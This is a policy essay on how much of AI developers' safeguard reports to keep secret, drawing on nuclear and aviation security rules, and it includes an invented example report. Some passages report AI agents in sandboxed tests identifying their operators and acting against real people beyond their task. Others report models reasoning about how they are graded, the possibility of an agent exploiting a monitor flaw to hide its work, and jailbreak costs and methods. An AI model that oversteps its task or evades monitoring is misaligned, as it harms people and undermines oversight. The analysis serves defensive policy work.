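In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described the two higher levels as not yet feasible. METR had deeper access during its stay at Anthropic than AAL-1 normally involves, but the stay was much shorter than an AAL-2 audit and covered only one part of the company's work.

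Finding auditors who are both competent and independent is harder than paying for them. A $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor.

The paper proposes giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public and other outsiders could get a summarised or redacted version.

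### Terms for embedded reviewers

Charnock and colleagues want the developer and reviewers to agree on terms before a review starts. Reviewers would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request. In return, reviewers might have to accept vetting, nondisclosure agreements, limits on taking notes away, and a waiting period before taking a job with a competitor.

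The paper's terms for publication would fix several weaknesses in METR's agreements:

- The developer gets a limited time to point out factual errors.
- It can redact sensitive information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable.
- The reviewer keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.
- The reviewer publishes a detailed report at least every three months, and the developer publishes a response.

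Suppose a reviewer writes in May that the 3,000-word limit is still in place, two months after the promised repair date. The developer could remove the number, but not the statement that a serious repair was late. The reviewer would add that the missing number doesn't affect the conclusion.

The redaction right could still be broad. Amodei's version covers text that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. A developer could call almost any bad news commercially sensitive, so the ban on removing unfavourable findings is very important. Under these terms the reviewer decides whether a redaction breaks that ban, which is better than leaving the decision to the developer, but a reviewer who hopes to keep the arrangement going may be slow to object.

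The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block a review's findings but not the announcement that the review had taken place. This would improve on METR's silent exit, because readers would know that a review had ended without a report. The paper's preferred option is a guarantee that developers cannot block findings at all.

A contract also can't keep a document secret from a court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The contract can require the reviewer to warn the developer about such a demand and ask the court for protection, but the court may refuse.

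Some outside review is becoming compulsory. Illinois' AI law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. The developer still picks the auditor, though, and an audit of compliance with one law may be much narrower than the reviews Charnock and colleagues have in mind.

### Britain's access to Anthropic's models

Government testers also need the companies' permission. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements. When Anthropic decided that an earlier model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body given access to judge its safety, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank CEPA. Within a week, the institute publicly warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

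In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its new model, Mythos 5.1, to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) said this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

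Anthropic may not have had much choice. About two weeks later, news came out that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). When Anthropic announced the model, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access, but it declined to comment on the request.

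The British government announced on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access after all. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as "very confident" of being able to test the latest models. But Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

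In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar point in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach. The institute is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about whether the model is safe.

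A statute would help, but perhaps less than the committee hopes. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but as the committee notes, most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If the White House told a company to wait and British law required it to hand over the model, the company might delay its British release.

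### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside reviewer also needs employees who are willing to talk. News emerged in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over alleged sharing of sensitive information. Some of that information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

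OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly say what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

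The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

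Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. An employee authorised to talk to a reviewer can still hand over something outside the review's scope, and a company can use a confidentiality policy to get rid of inconvenient people. Either way, the researchers fear that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the firings have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may well give the next reviewer only what a manager has approved in writing.

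Charnock and colleagues propose protecting reviewers from legal action for work within the agreed scope. The OpenAI case is a good reason to extend similar protection to employees who answer reviewers' questions. The agreement could list the subjects employees may discuss and name someone to settle doubtful cases quickly. The company could not later call a conversation within those limits a breach.

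### What formal clearance would add

A government could instead vet readers of the full version and legally require them to protect what they read. The vetting could be a full national security clearance or something lighter, like the FBI check that readers of nuclear security plans must pass.

One benefit of a statute would be legal penalties. Unlike a nondisclosure agreement, a statute could bind a stranger who receives a leaked report, and a criminal penalty might deter a reviewer who has little money to lose in a lawsuit. The statute might also make developers more willing to show reviewers the dangerous pages. If it defined who counted as an authorised reader, an employee in Korbak's position could cite that definition.

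The other benefit is access to government secrets, such as the nuclear weapons information needed to judge some of a model's answers and the NSA's classified test of hacking ability. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits may need people with security clearances, partly for this reason.

However, a clearance can't show that a reviewer is competent or independent. The background check is designed to find people who might leak secrets or be open to pressure from a foreign government, not people who will be too lenient with the company they are reviewing.

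### What clearance would cost

TSA needed about three weeks in 2007 to run a fairly light check on lawyers, and a full security clearance can take many months. METR and Redwood Research were working at OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. If they had needed new clearances first, the investigation might have started after OpenAI had replaced the systems involved. A standing list of cleared reviewers would avoid most of this delay, but someone would have to pay to maintain it.

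It would also exclude many experts, because the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens and much of the relevant expertise is elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, has authors at Oxford, Cambridge and the Université de Montréal. Even the British government's testers, who have found serious weaknesses in American companies' safeguards, would need a special arrangement between the two governments.

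The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from the British defence think tank RUSI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the order shut out people defending computer networks in partner countries. A clearance rule would be more orderly than a ban by nationality, but it could exclude many of the same people.

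University researchers who are citizens might also decline to take part, because their careers depend on publishing. The government generally requires people with access to its most sensitive secrets to submit related writing for review before publishing. A reviewer who had just won editorial control from the developer could lose some of it to a federal agency, which would be especially awkward if the report criticised that agency's own tests.

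The pool of reviewers is already small. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers between assignments so that they don't get too close to one company, but this works only if there are enough reviewers. Requiring clearance would shrink the pool further, and the remaining reviewers would depend on both the developer that gave them access and the government that could withdraw their clearance.

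A lighter background check would avoid some of these problems. It could be open to foreigners, take only weeks and still carry penalties for leaks. It would not give access to government secrets, but most of a safeguard report contains none. For example, a description of the 3,000-word filter is dangerous but not classified, so its readers wouldn't need a Top Secret clearance.

### Using federally funded research centres

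For the parts that do involve classified information, reviewers could come from the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as outside assessors of the NSA's test. These centres are privately run but work mainly for the federal government, and they already have cleared staff and secure buildings. The proposal names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (home to CERT/CC), a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and a national security centre run by MITRE.

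The Defense Department would designate suitable centres, and federal agencies would still make the final decision on each model. According to the proposal, an extra assessor would add time and cost, but this is manageable because the centres already have government contracts and the necessary staff.

The centres' strongest qualification is that they don't depend on AI companies for funding. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they have less reason than METR to worry about whether a developer will invite them back. They already work with the agencies involved, which should make sharing secret material easier.

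As government contractors, though, they might hesitate to criticise the NSA, and the public might never see a report that did. Their staff would also face the usual limits on nationality and publication.

The proposal is about measuring how well models can hack, but the centres could also do some of the work of reading safeguard reports. For example, a centre could test a filter against secret nuclear questions and tell METR only how often the filter failed. METR could then use the failure rate in a public review without any of its staff needing a clearance, if the government agreed to release it.

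## Where does the comparison with nuclear and aviation security break down?

The nuclear and aviation rules are based on the assumption that attackers who haven't read the security plan will know much less about the defences than those who have. This assumption is often wrong for a chatbot, though it is usually right for a reactor.

Comparisons of these industries tend to start from how bad an attack could be. Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) calls nuclear power, aviation and frontier AI development "security-critical" because the worst event in each could kill thousands of people within months. It therefore uses the first two as templates for reporting AI incidents. Severity is a good reason to make companies report incidents but a weaker reason for secrecy, because secrecy helps only if attackers can't easily learn the same information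 another way.

### When hiding a defence works

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. In its modern form, the second rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can quickly replace a key that the enemy captures, but if the enemy learns the design of a cipher that depended on secrecy, the army has to invent and distribute a new cipher.

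The principle warns against relying on a secret that is hard to replace. The hypothetical filter with the 3,000-word limit is a bad design by that standard, because the developer can't change the limit quickly. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design, and governments keep some ciphers secret as an extra layer of protection.

The law professor Peter Swire tried to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, concluded that both are often wrong. His model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Swire named the four possible combinations, and a safeguard report could contain an example of each:

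| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing: a bypass that works on several companies' models | Military: the harmful questions in a biological test |
| Helps attackers little | Open source: the general design of a filter | Public domain: a refusal message that every user can see |

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire from 2001, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain how much attackers gain from disclosure. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but if he survives, or his friends see him fall, the next one will walk around it. Hiding a defence therefore works badly against people who can attack repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Hackers can usually do all of this, so disclosing how a firewall works gives them little that they wouldn't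 soon discover. A hidden camera is different, because a trespasser can walk past it many times without learning that it exists.

The model ranks these factors only as high or low. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack objected that it is hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed, and said surveillance seemed the one clear case for secrecy.

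### Whether defenders can use the information

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, emphasized what defenders can do with a disclosure. They were responding to a debate over GPT-2, a language model whose largest versions OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed arguments from software security, which Shevlane and Dafoe thought might not apply.

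A vendor can usually fix a software flaw completely and send the fix to everyone at little expense, but many other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble these cases more often than it resembled software flaws. They cited criminals who had faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting a trust in familiar voices that no patch can remove.

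"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. Such research most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves.

That argument applies only partly to safeguard reports. Shevlane and Dafoe think the case for disclosure is stronger when one company can apply a fix for everyone, as the developer of a closed model can. But they also warn that knowledge of a detector can help people evade it, and an output filter is a detector. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that Grover's articles were harder to detect if they had already got past a detector.

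*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, reports that every weakness it found in four leading models belonged to a known class of attack. Other developers were already using defences against those attacks and had described them publicly. Defenders could therefore have learned a great deal from public information, but two of the four companies evidently hadn't made full use of it.

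AI is also changing who can apply published research. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of whether coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, many people will be able to use published methods that they could not have followed on their own.

### Practising on the target

Attackers can't practise on a real reactor, because a failed attempt could get them killed or imprisoned and would alert the guards. Swire thought the power grid might be similar, because attackers can't tell beforehand how its control centres depend on one another. FERC's simulation of substation failures was sensitive partly because it was a kind of rehearsal. An attack on airport security can be partly rehearsed, because passengers see much of the screening procedure every time they fly, but they can't keep testing it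 with a real weapon.

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot from home. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the four models. It then estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the fields tested and $24 for hacking alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

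Government testers usually measure expert time instead. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. By then it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but they were getting harder to find. Finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed overall had risen from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

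Resistance to jailbreaks has improved unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours in spring 2026 to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. Requiring FBI checks and locked containers makes little sense for information that a skilled tester could discover within hours.

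However, a chatbot's owner can make practice slow and expensive. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), part of an exchange about Swire's model, debates whether attackers can run any program as often as they need to. Swire answered that they can't if the program runs on somebody else's system and they lack continuous access. This describes a closed chatbot well. If a developer suspends accounts after 20 blocked requests, an attacker whose search involves 10,000 blocked requests will use up 500 accounts. Opening that many takes time and money, and creates a pattern that the developer may notice.

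Account bans don't stop people from practising elsewhere, though. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on frontier systems. An attacker can do most of the learning on a private computer, where no company is watching, and use the monitored account only for the final attempts.

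### How long a secret stays useful

A reactor's layout may stay much the same for decades, while an AI safeguard can change within days. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI jailbroke the model, and that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, US government testers used two flaws in ChatGPT Agent for an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

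The reports also change quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later, partly to say more about the limits of its alignment tests. If a background check takes three weeks, the information it is meant to protect could easily stop being secret before the check is finished.

However, some weaknesses survive from one version to the next. A developer may retrain a filter to block particular prompts without fixing the weakness that made them work. FAR.AI built some successful attacks from parts that it says a person could find on public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes, so new models were still vulnerable to techniques that were already known. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

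A safeguard report can contain facts about the same weakness that need protection for different lengths of time. The exact wording of a jailbreak may be useless within a week, while an explanation of why the filter missed it could help attackers with the next three models. The nuclear rule on corrected defects accounts for a similar problem, since other plants may have the same defect.

### The author's interest in secrecy

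The comparison breaks down over government oversight of security plans, which nuclear plants, airports and AI developers all write themselves. The NRC tells a nuclear plant which attackers to prepare for, inspects its security, stages mock attacks and can require repairs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require an AI developer to follow the plan it has described, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for that plan. Ortega wants a government agency to be able to order changes to a developer's safeguards after an incident.

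Without such an agency, the company that owns the secret also decides whether disclosing it would be dangerous. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which summarises later work by Swire, distinguishes secrecy for security from secrecy to beat rivals. These motives are hard for outsiders to separate in a safeguard report, because a developer that hides the 3,000-word limit may have both.

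Competition might correct some of this. Swire argued that companies want to understand software before they rely on it, so sellers in a competitive market have a reason to be open. But a bank that buys a chatbot mainly wants to know whether it will leak the bank's data or block legitimate work. If the chatbot helps a stranger make a weapon, the bank suffers no more than anyone else, so it has little reason to insist on reading the biological safeguards section.

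Giving the decision to a government agency would help, but agencies have their own reasons to hide things. Swire expected agencies to be even more secretive than companies because agencies have no sales to lose. TSA's attempt to blur video of a congressman's pat-down is some evidence for his view.

In one respect, AI claims are easier to check than nuclear ones. The remote access that lets an attacker practise also lets an independent tester compare companies. FAR.AI notes that developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with the previous one. FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks on four companies' models, whereas a campaign group can't test the guards at four reactors. Such tests are better at showing that a safeguard is weak than that it is strong enough, and FAR.AI warns that a good result doesn't certify a model as secure. Still, they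 make it harder for a developer to use redactions to conceal a bad safeguard. The British government also acknowledges that protection varies across companies in its announcement of AISI's results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but a customer would need to know which companies' safeguards are weaker.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are much like the master-key locks, since the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded. It also can't close users' accounts or make them run its filters. Some safeguards, however, are part of the model itself. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had tried to make them safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The method worked and was selective, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains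 the model further.

Swire thought secrecy made more sense for flaws that nobody can fix, because disclosing them helps attackers without leading to a repair. That reasoning is weak for open-weight models, since an attacker with a copy can test it indefinitely without being noticed. Hiding how a model's refusals work would mostly inconvenience researchers and the companies that host it. The developer's earlier decision about whether to release the weights is the one that resembles guarding nuclear material.

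Open models also reduce the value of secrets about closed ones, because an attacker has less need to get past a closed model's filter once a free model can do the same work. In mid-2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But the newest closed models will still have abilities that no open model has, and their filters will protect those abilities. The gap may also be different in biology.

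### AI models as readers

The nuclear rules keep security plans from saboteurs, but an AI safeguard report may also have to be kept from the model it covers, which could read it. The public summary would probably end up in the training data of later models, including other companies'. The full version would be on company systems, where AI agents increasingly work. Delaney and colleagues note that models in internal use often have access to safety evaluations, security controls and private code.

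This matters most for reports on how a company controls its own agents. An agent that read a description of the flaw METR found in Anthropic's monitor could have used the flaw to hide its work. A detailed account of safety tests could also help a model recognise when it is being tested. The revised OpenAI system card already has a section on GPT-6 Astra reasoning about how it will be graded.

AI agents can discover more than their operators intend. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Later that year, agents in an AISI hacking test went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment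 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests live.

Neither case involved an agent exploiting a safeguard report, so the danger is still partly speculative, but it affects decisions about what to publish. Delaney and colleagues recommend putting details of protections against malicious employees in a confidential annex, and consider the material on AI misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary. That is sensible if the concern is human readers, but if a misbehaving model might read the summary, the details of how the company monitors its agents also need protection.

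Some existing rules would work on an AI agent that reads these reports. A developer can apply the need-to-know rule to an agent as easily as to an employee, by denying it access to files that its task doesn't require. Background checks are harder to adapt. The nearest equivalent is to test how the model behaves, which is less informative if the model can recognise the test. A developer can also leave its own reports out of its training data, but it can't make other companies leave them out of theirs.

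### Where the comparison holds best

The nuclear rule on uncorrected defects fits weaknesses that an AI developer hasn't fixed well. Attackers might find such a weakness by testing, but many lack the money, skill or patience. Publishing a method that costs $14,000 to find would give it to all of them for free. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. Security experts also told Swire that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Secrecy helps much less when anyone can jailbreak a model for $58, and in that case the developer should concentrate on fixing the weakness.

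Dangerous biological and chemical test content is more like nuclear weapons information than like a plant's security plan. A list of questions that a weapon-maker would need to answer, with the correct answers, stays dangerous after the developer has repaired the filter. An attacker also can't reconstruct the list just by testing a well-protected chatbot. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing research on how to make a virus helps defenders less if the virus is very hard to vaccinate against. The test content may need protection for many years, but the developer can usually publish the number of questions and the model's overall score.

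Monitoring thresholds are like Swire's hidden camera. An attacker whose account is closed may not learn which request triggered the closure or how many earlier requests counted toward it. An attacker willing to lose enough accounts could estimate the threshold, but the developer can respond by changing it or varying it randomly between accounts, much as Swire suggested moving the hidden pits every night. Such a threshold is close to a key in Kerckhoffs's sense because it is easy to replace if it leaks.

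Even so, secrecy about monitoring can prevent people from checking whether it goes too far. Swire discussed Carnivore, an FBI system for reading suspects' email, and doubted that publishing its code would make it work better. But he thought publication might be justified if it let people check that the FBI wasn't collecting too much. Chatbot users have a similar interest in knowing when a company's staff can read their conversations. A developer can disclose this, and which subjects attract attention, without revealing how many blocked requests will get an account closed.

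## Which features would transfer to AI safeguard reports, and how would they work together?

Most features of the American regimes would suit AI safeguard reports, though many would need changes first. Together they would determine which passages a developer may withhold, for how long, and who may read them in the meantime. Everyone else would still need enough information to judge whether the safeguards work.

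### Deciding what to withhold

A stated harm test would suit AI safeguard reports if it followed the nuclear statute's wording. A developer could then withhold a passage only if publishing it would significantly increase the likelihood of serious misuse. FERC's looser wording, "could be useful" to an attacker, would cover most of a technical report. The decision should also depend on whether attackers could easily learn the same information by trying the chatbot.

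Trade secrets would fail this test. A developer could leave them out of the public summary but would have to show them to the reviewer and label them as trade secrets. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), a person who knows about past dealings with the companies says their most valued intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as its two reasons for redacting text, but only in a general notice, so readers can't tell which reason applies to a particular gap.

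A closed list of protected items would suit AI safeguard reports if it named kinds of fact, such as working jailbreaks, unfixed weaknesses, harmful test questions and monitoring thresholds. The NRC's list includes whole types of document, and an AI list that did the same would hide entire reports. Each fact should still have to pass the harm test. The list will soon be out of date, so the regulator should be able to add a new kind of fact for perhaps 90 days while it consults on a permanent change.

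The duty to impose only the minimum restriction suits AI safeguard reports, but somebody has to apply it to each passage. A reviewer with the full report could ask whether rounding a number, cutting one phrase or publishing a month later would be enough.

Portion marking is suitable as it stands. The rest of the scheme depends on it, because a passage can't have its own readers, release date and reason for protection unless the developer marks it separately. Marking is easy if the developer does it while writing the report.

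AI safeguard reports could use a named designator outside the company, but the role would have to change. An outsider could not do all the marking, because the developer's engineers know the system best. The developer should therefore propose each mark and give a reason, and the designator should accept or reject it within about ten working days. The passage would stay confidential until the designator decides. The public summary should name the designator so that critics know whom to ask.

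### Deciding how long to withhold it

Treating fixed and unfixed weaknesses differently would suit AI safeguard reports and is probably the most valuable feature to transfer. It also needs a repair deadline and an outside test of whether the repair worked, both taken from software security.

Automatic expiry would suit AI safeguard reports with some changes. FERC's five-year limit is too long for AI, and its expiry doesn't by itself release anything. Each withheld passage in an AI report should have its own release date, or an event that triggers release, and the developer should have to publish the passage then unless it is granted an extension. However, the method of exploiting a very dangerous weakness should stay secret until the developer repairs the weakness, and test questions about weapons should get a yearly review instead of a release date.

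### Deciding who may read it

Background checks would transfer if adapted. People who read working jailbreaks or weapons questions should pass a light check that is open to foreigners, because requiring a full security clearance for every report would exclude too many experts. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers more access to the government's programmes for vetting staff. Outside reviewers could use the same programmes.

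A need-to-know rule with a neutral arbiter would also suit AI safeguard reports if it were changed. The reviewer should see everything, because nobody can ask for a passage without knowing it exists. The rule would work better for other readers, such as academics and rival developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's full study of jailbreaks, offers its unredacted version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and "established security researchers". This is simple, but FAR.AI decides who counts as established. Under a statutory scheme, a researcher refused access could appeal to someone outside both the company and the regulator.

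Public reading rooms are unsuitable because a single page of an AI safeguard report could do damage. For reviewers, supervised reading on the developer's own systems is a reasonable substitute. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees observe outside teams. Logging which files a reviewer opens would give the company some of the same protection as an observer, and staff might speak more freely without a colleague watching.

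Penalties would transfer with some changes. An AI law should punish unfounded claims of secrecy as well as leaks. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes and found that weak enforcement made them less effective. But a developer that discovers it has withheld too much should have a reason to admit it. Brundage and colleagues discuss reduced penalties for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases.

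A required public summary is suitable for AI safeguard reports and essential. The developer should file it at the same time as the full report, as under FERC's rule.

### Two existing proposals

In an April 2026 paper, Delaney and colleagues designed a reporting system for models that companies use internally. It covers AI agents that misbehave on their own and employees who steal or misuse a model. In both cases, the developer presents evidence on whether the agent or employee has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

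The regulator receives a report that is as complete as reasonably possible. The public gets a summary, from which the developer may remove text to protect intellectual property or public safety. The developer describes its defences against malicious employees in a separate confidential annex, because such an employee could use the description as a guide. If a new model or a serious incident largely invalidates the developer's safety argument, the developer must send a comprehensive update within 14 days. It also reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

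The separate annex is worth copying because the regulator can show it to fewer people than the rest of the report. The paper also recommends that developers present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they left out any listed type of evidence. Without an explanation, readers can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

The proposal has two weaknesses. It would put every developer's full report in the regulator's files, even though the intrusion into the chemical security system is a good reason to keep the most dangerous pages on developers' own systems. It also leaves open who would settle a dispute over a redaction.

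*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of what a model can do in chemistry and biology. The standard has 28 criteria, most with a minimum level and a stricter level for full credit. For example, a report must state how many questions the model answered. To get full credit, a developer that used only part of a longer test must also explain how it chose the questions.

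A developer can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and says so in the report. That party then provides a statement about them. The paper also shows how to mark a cut. Its sample answer replaces part of a laboratory protocol with a note that four steps, about 600 words, are missing.

This would work for safeguard reports, but the independent party should have to say whether the missing details change the conclusion, because readers would learn very little if it only confirmed that it had received them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as government institutes. Those developers would need to disclose little more to get such a statement.

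STREAM grades only how tests are reported, so a developer could get full marks for describing terrible tests thoroughly. Its first version also isn't sufficient for red-teaming, which provides much of the evidence in a safeguard report.

### What the public summary must contain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Requiring the same contents from all of them would make their claims easier to compare:

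- The conclusion should specify which kinds of misuse it covers and how much protection the developer considers enough. "Our safeguards are robust" is too vague to be wrong.
- The account of the test design should explain who the testers were, how long they had, which safeguards were switched on and what result would have counted as failure. The developer should also say whether it chose that failure mark before seeing the results.
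- The headline numbers should include the number of attempts and a margin of error. A detection rate needs a false-positive rate beside it, because a filter that blocks everything will catch every attack.
- A note at each gap should give the kind of text removed, its approximate length, the reason and the expected release date.
- A named reviewer who has read the full version should sign a statement on whether the missing text would change a reader's view of the conclusion.

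All of this should be in one document. STREAM gives no credit for information that a developer has published elsewhere, because readers may never find it.

### An invented report

The developer with the 3,000-word filter, here called Larkfield, is fictional, as are all its figures. On 2 February, Larkfield files its full report and a public summary. Larkfield concludes that its safeguards make the model impractical for a novice who wants help with a biological weapon.

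Larkfield tested its filter on 2,000 disguised harmful requests, 400 in each of five subjects, and the filter blocked 1,960. It also wrongly blocked 20 of 5,000 ordinary biology questions. Eight outside experts then spent 50 hours each trying to defeat the safeguards. They found two serious weaknesses, and Larkfield has repaired one.

| Item in the full version | Who may read it on 2 February | Why | When it becomes public |
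|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate: 98% | Anyone | It is the main evidence for the conclusion and reveals no method | At once |
| False-positive rate: 0.4% | Anyone | Biologists and other customers bear the cost of false alarms | At once |
| Expert testing: 400 hours | Anyone | Readers need it to judge how hard the testers tried | At once |
| Managers' refusal to pay for a second round of testing | Anyone | It is embarrassing but almost useless to an attacker | At once |
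| Time before staff look at a suspended account: three days | Anyone | The delay is harmless now that suspension is automatic | At once |
| Alert threshold: 20 blocked requests, which also suspends the account | Reviewer; Larkfield's monitoring staff | An attacker could stop at 19 | When Larkfield replaces the threshold |
| The 2,000 harmful requests, with model answers | Reviewer and government weapons experts, after a background check and on Larkfield's systems | They would help a weapon-maker even after every repair | No set date; yearly review |
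| Unfixed weakness: the filter reads only the last 3,000 words | Reviewer; engineers working on the repair; developers with similar filters | Anyone could exploit it immediately | When an outside tester confirms the repair, due on 15 March |
| Fixed weakness: until 11 January, the filter ignored text inside images | Reviewer; other developers | Other companies' filters may have the same fault | 10 February, after other developers have had 30 days to check |
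| Training method that cut the filter's running costs by 40% | Reviewer | It is a trade secret and doesn't qualify for the protective label | When Larkfield chooses |

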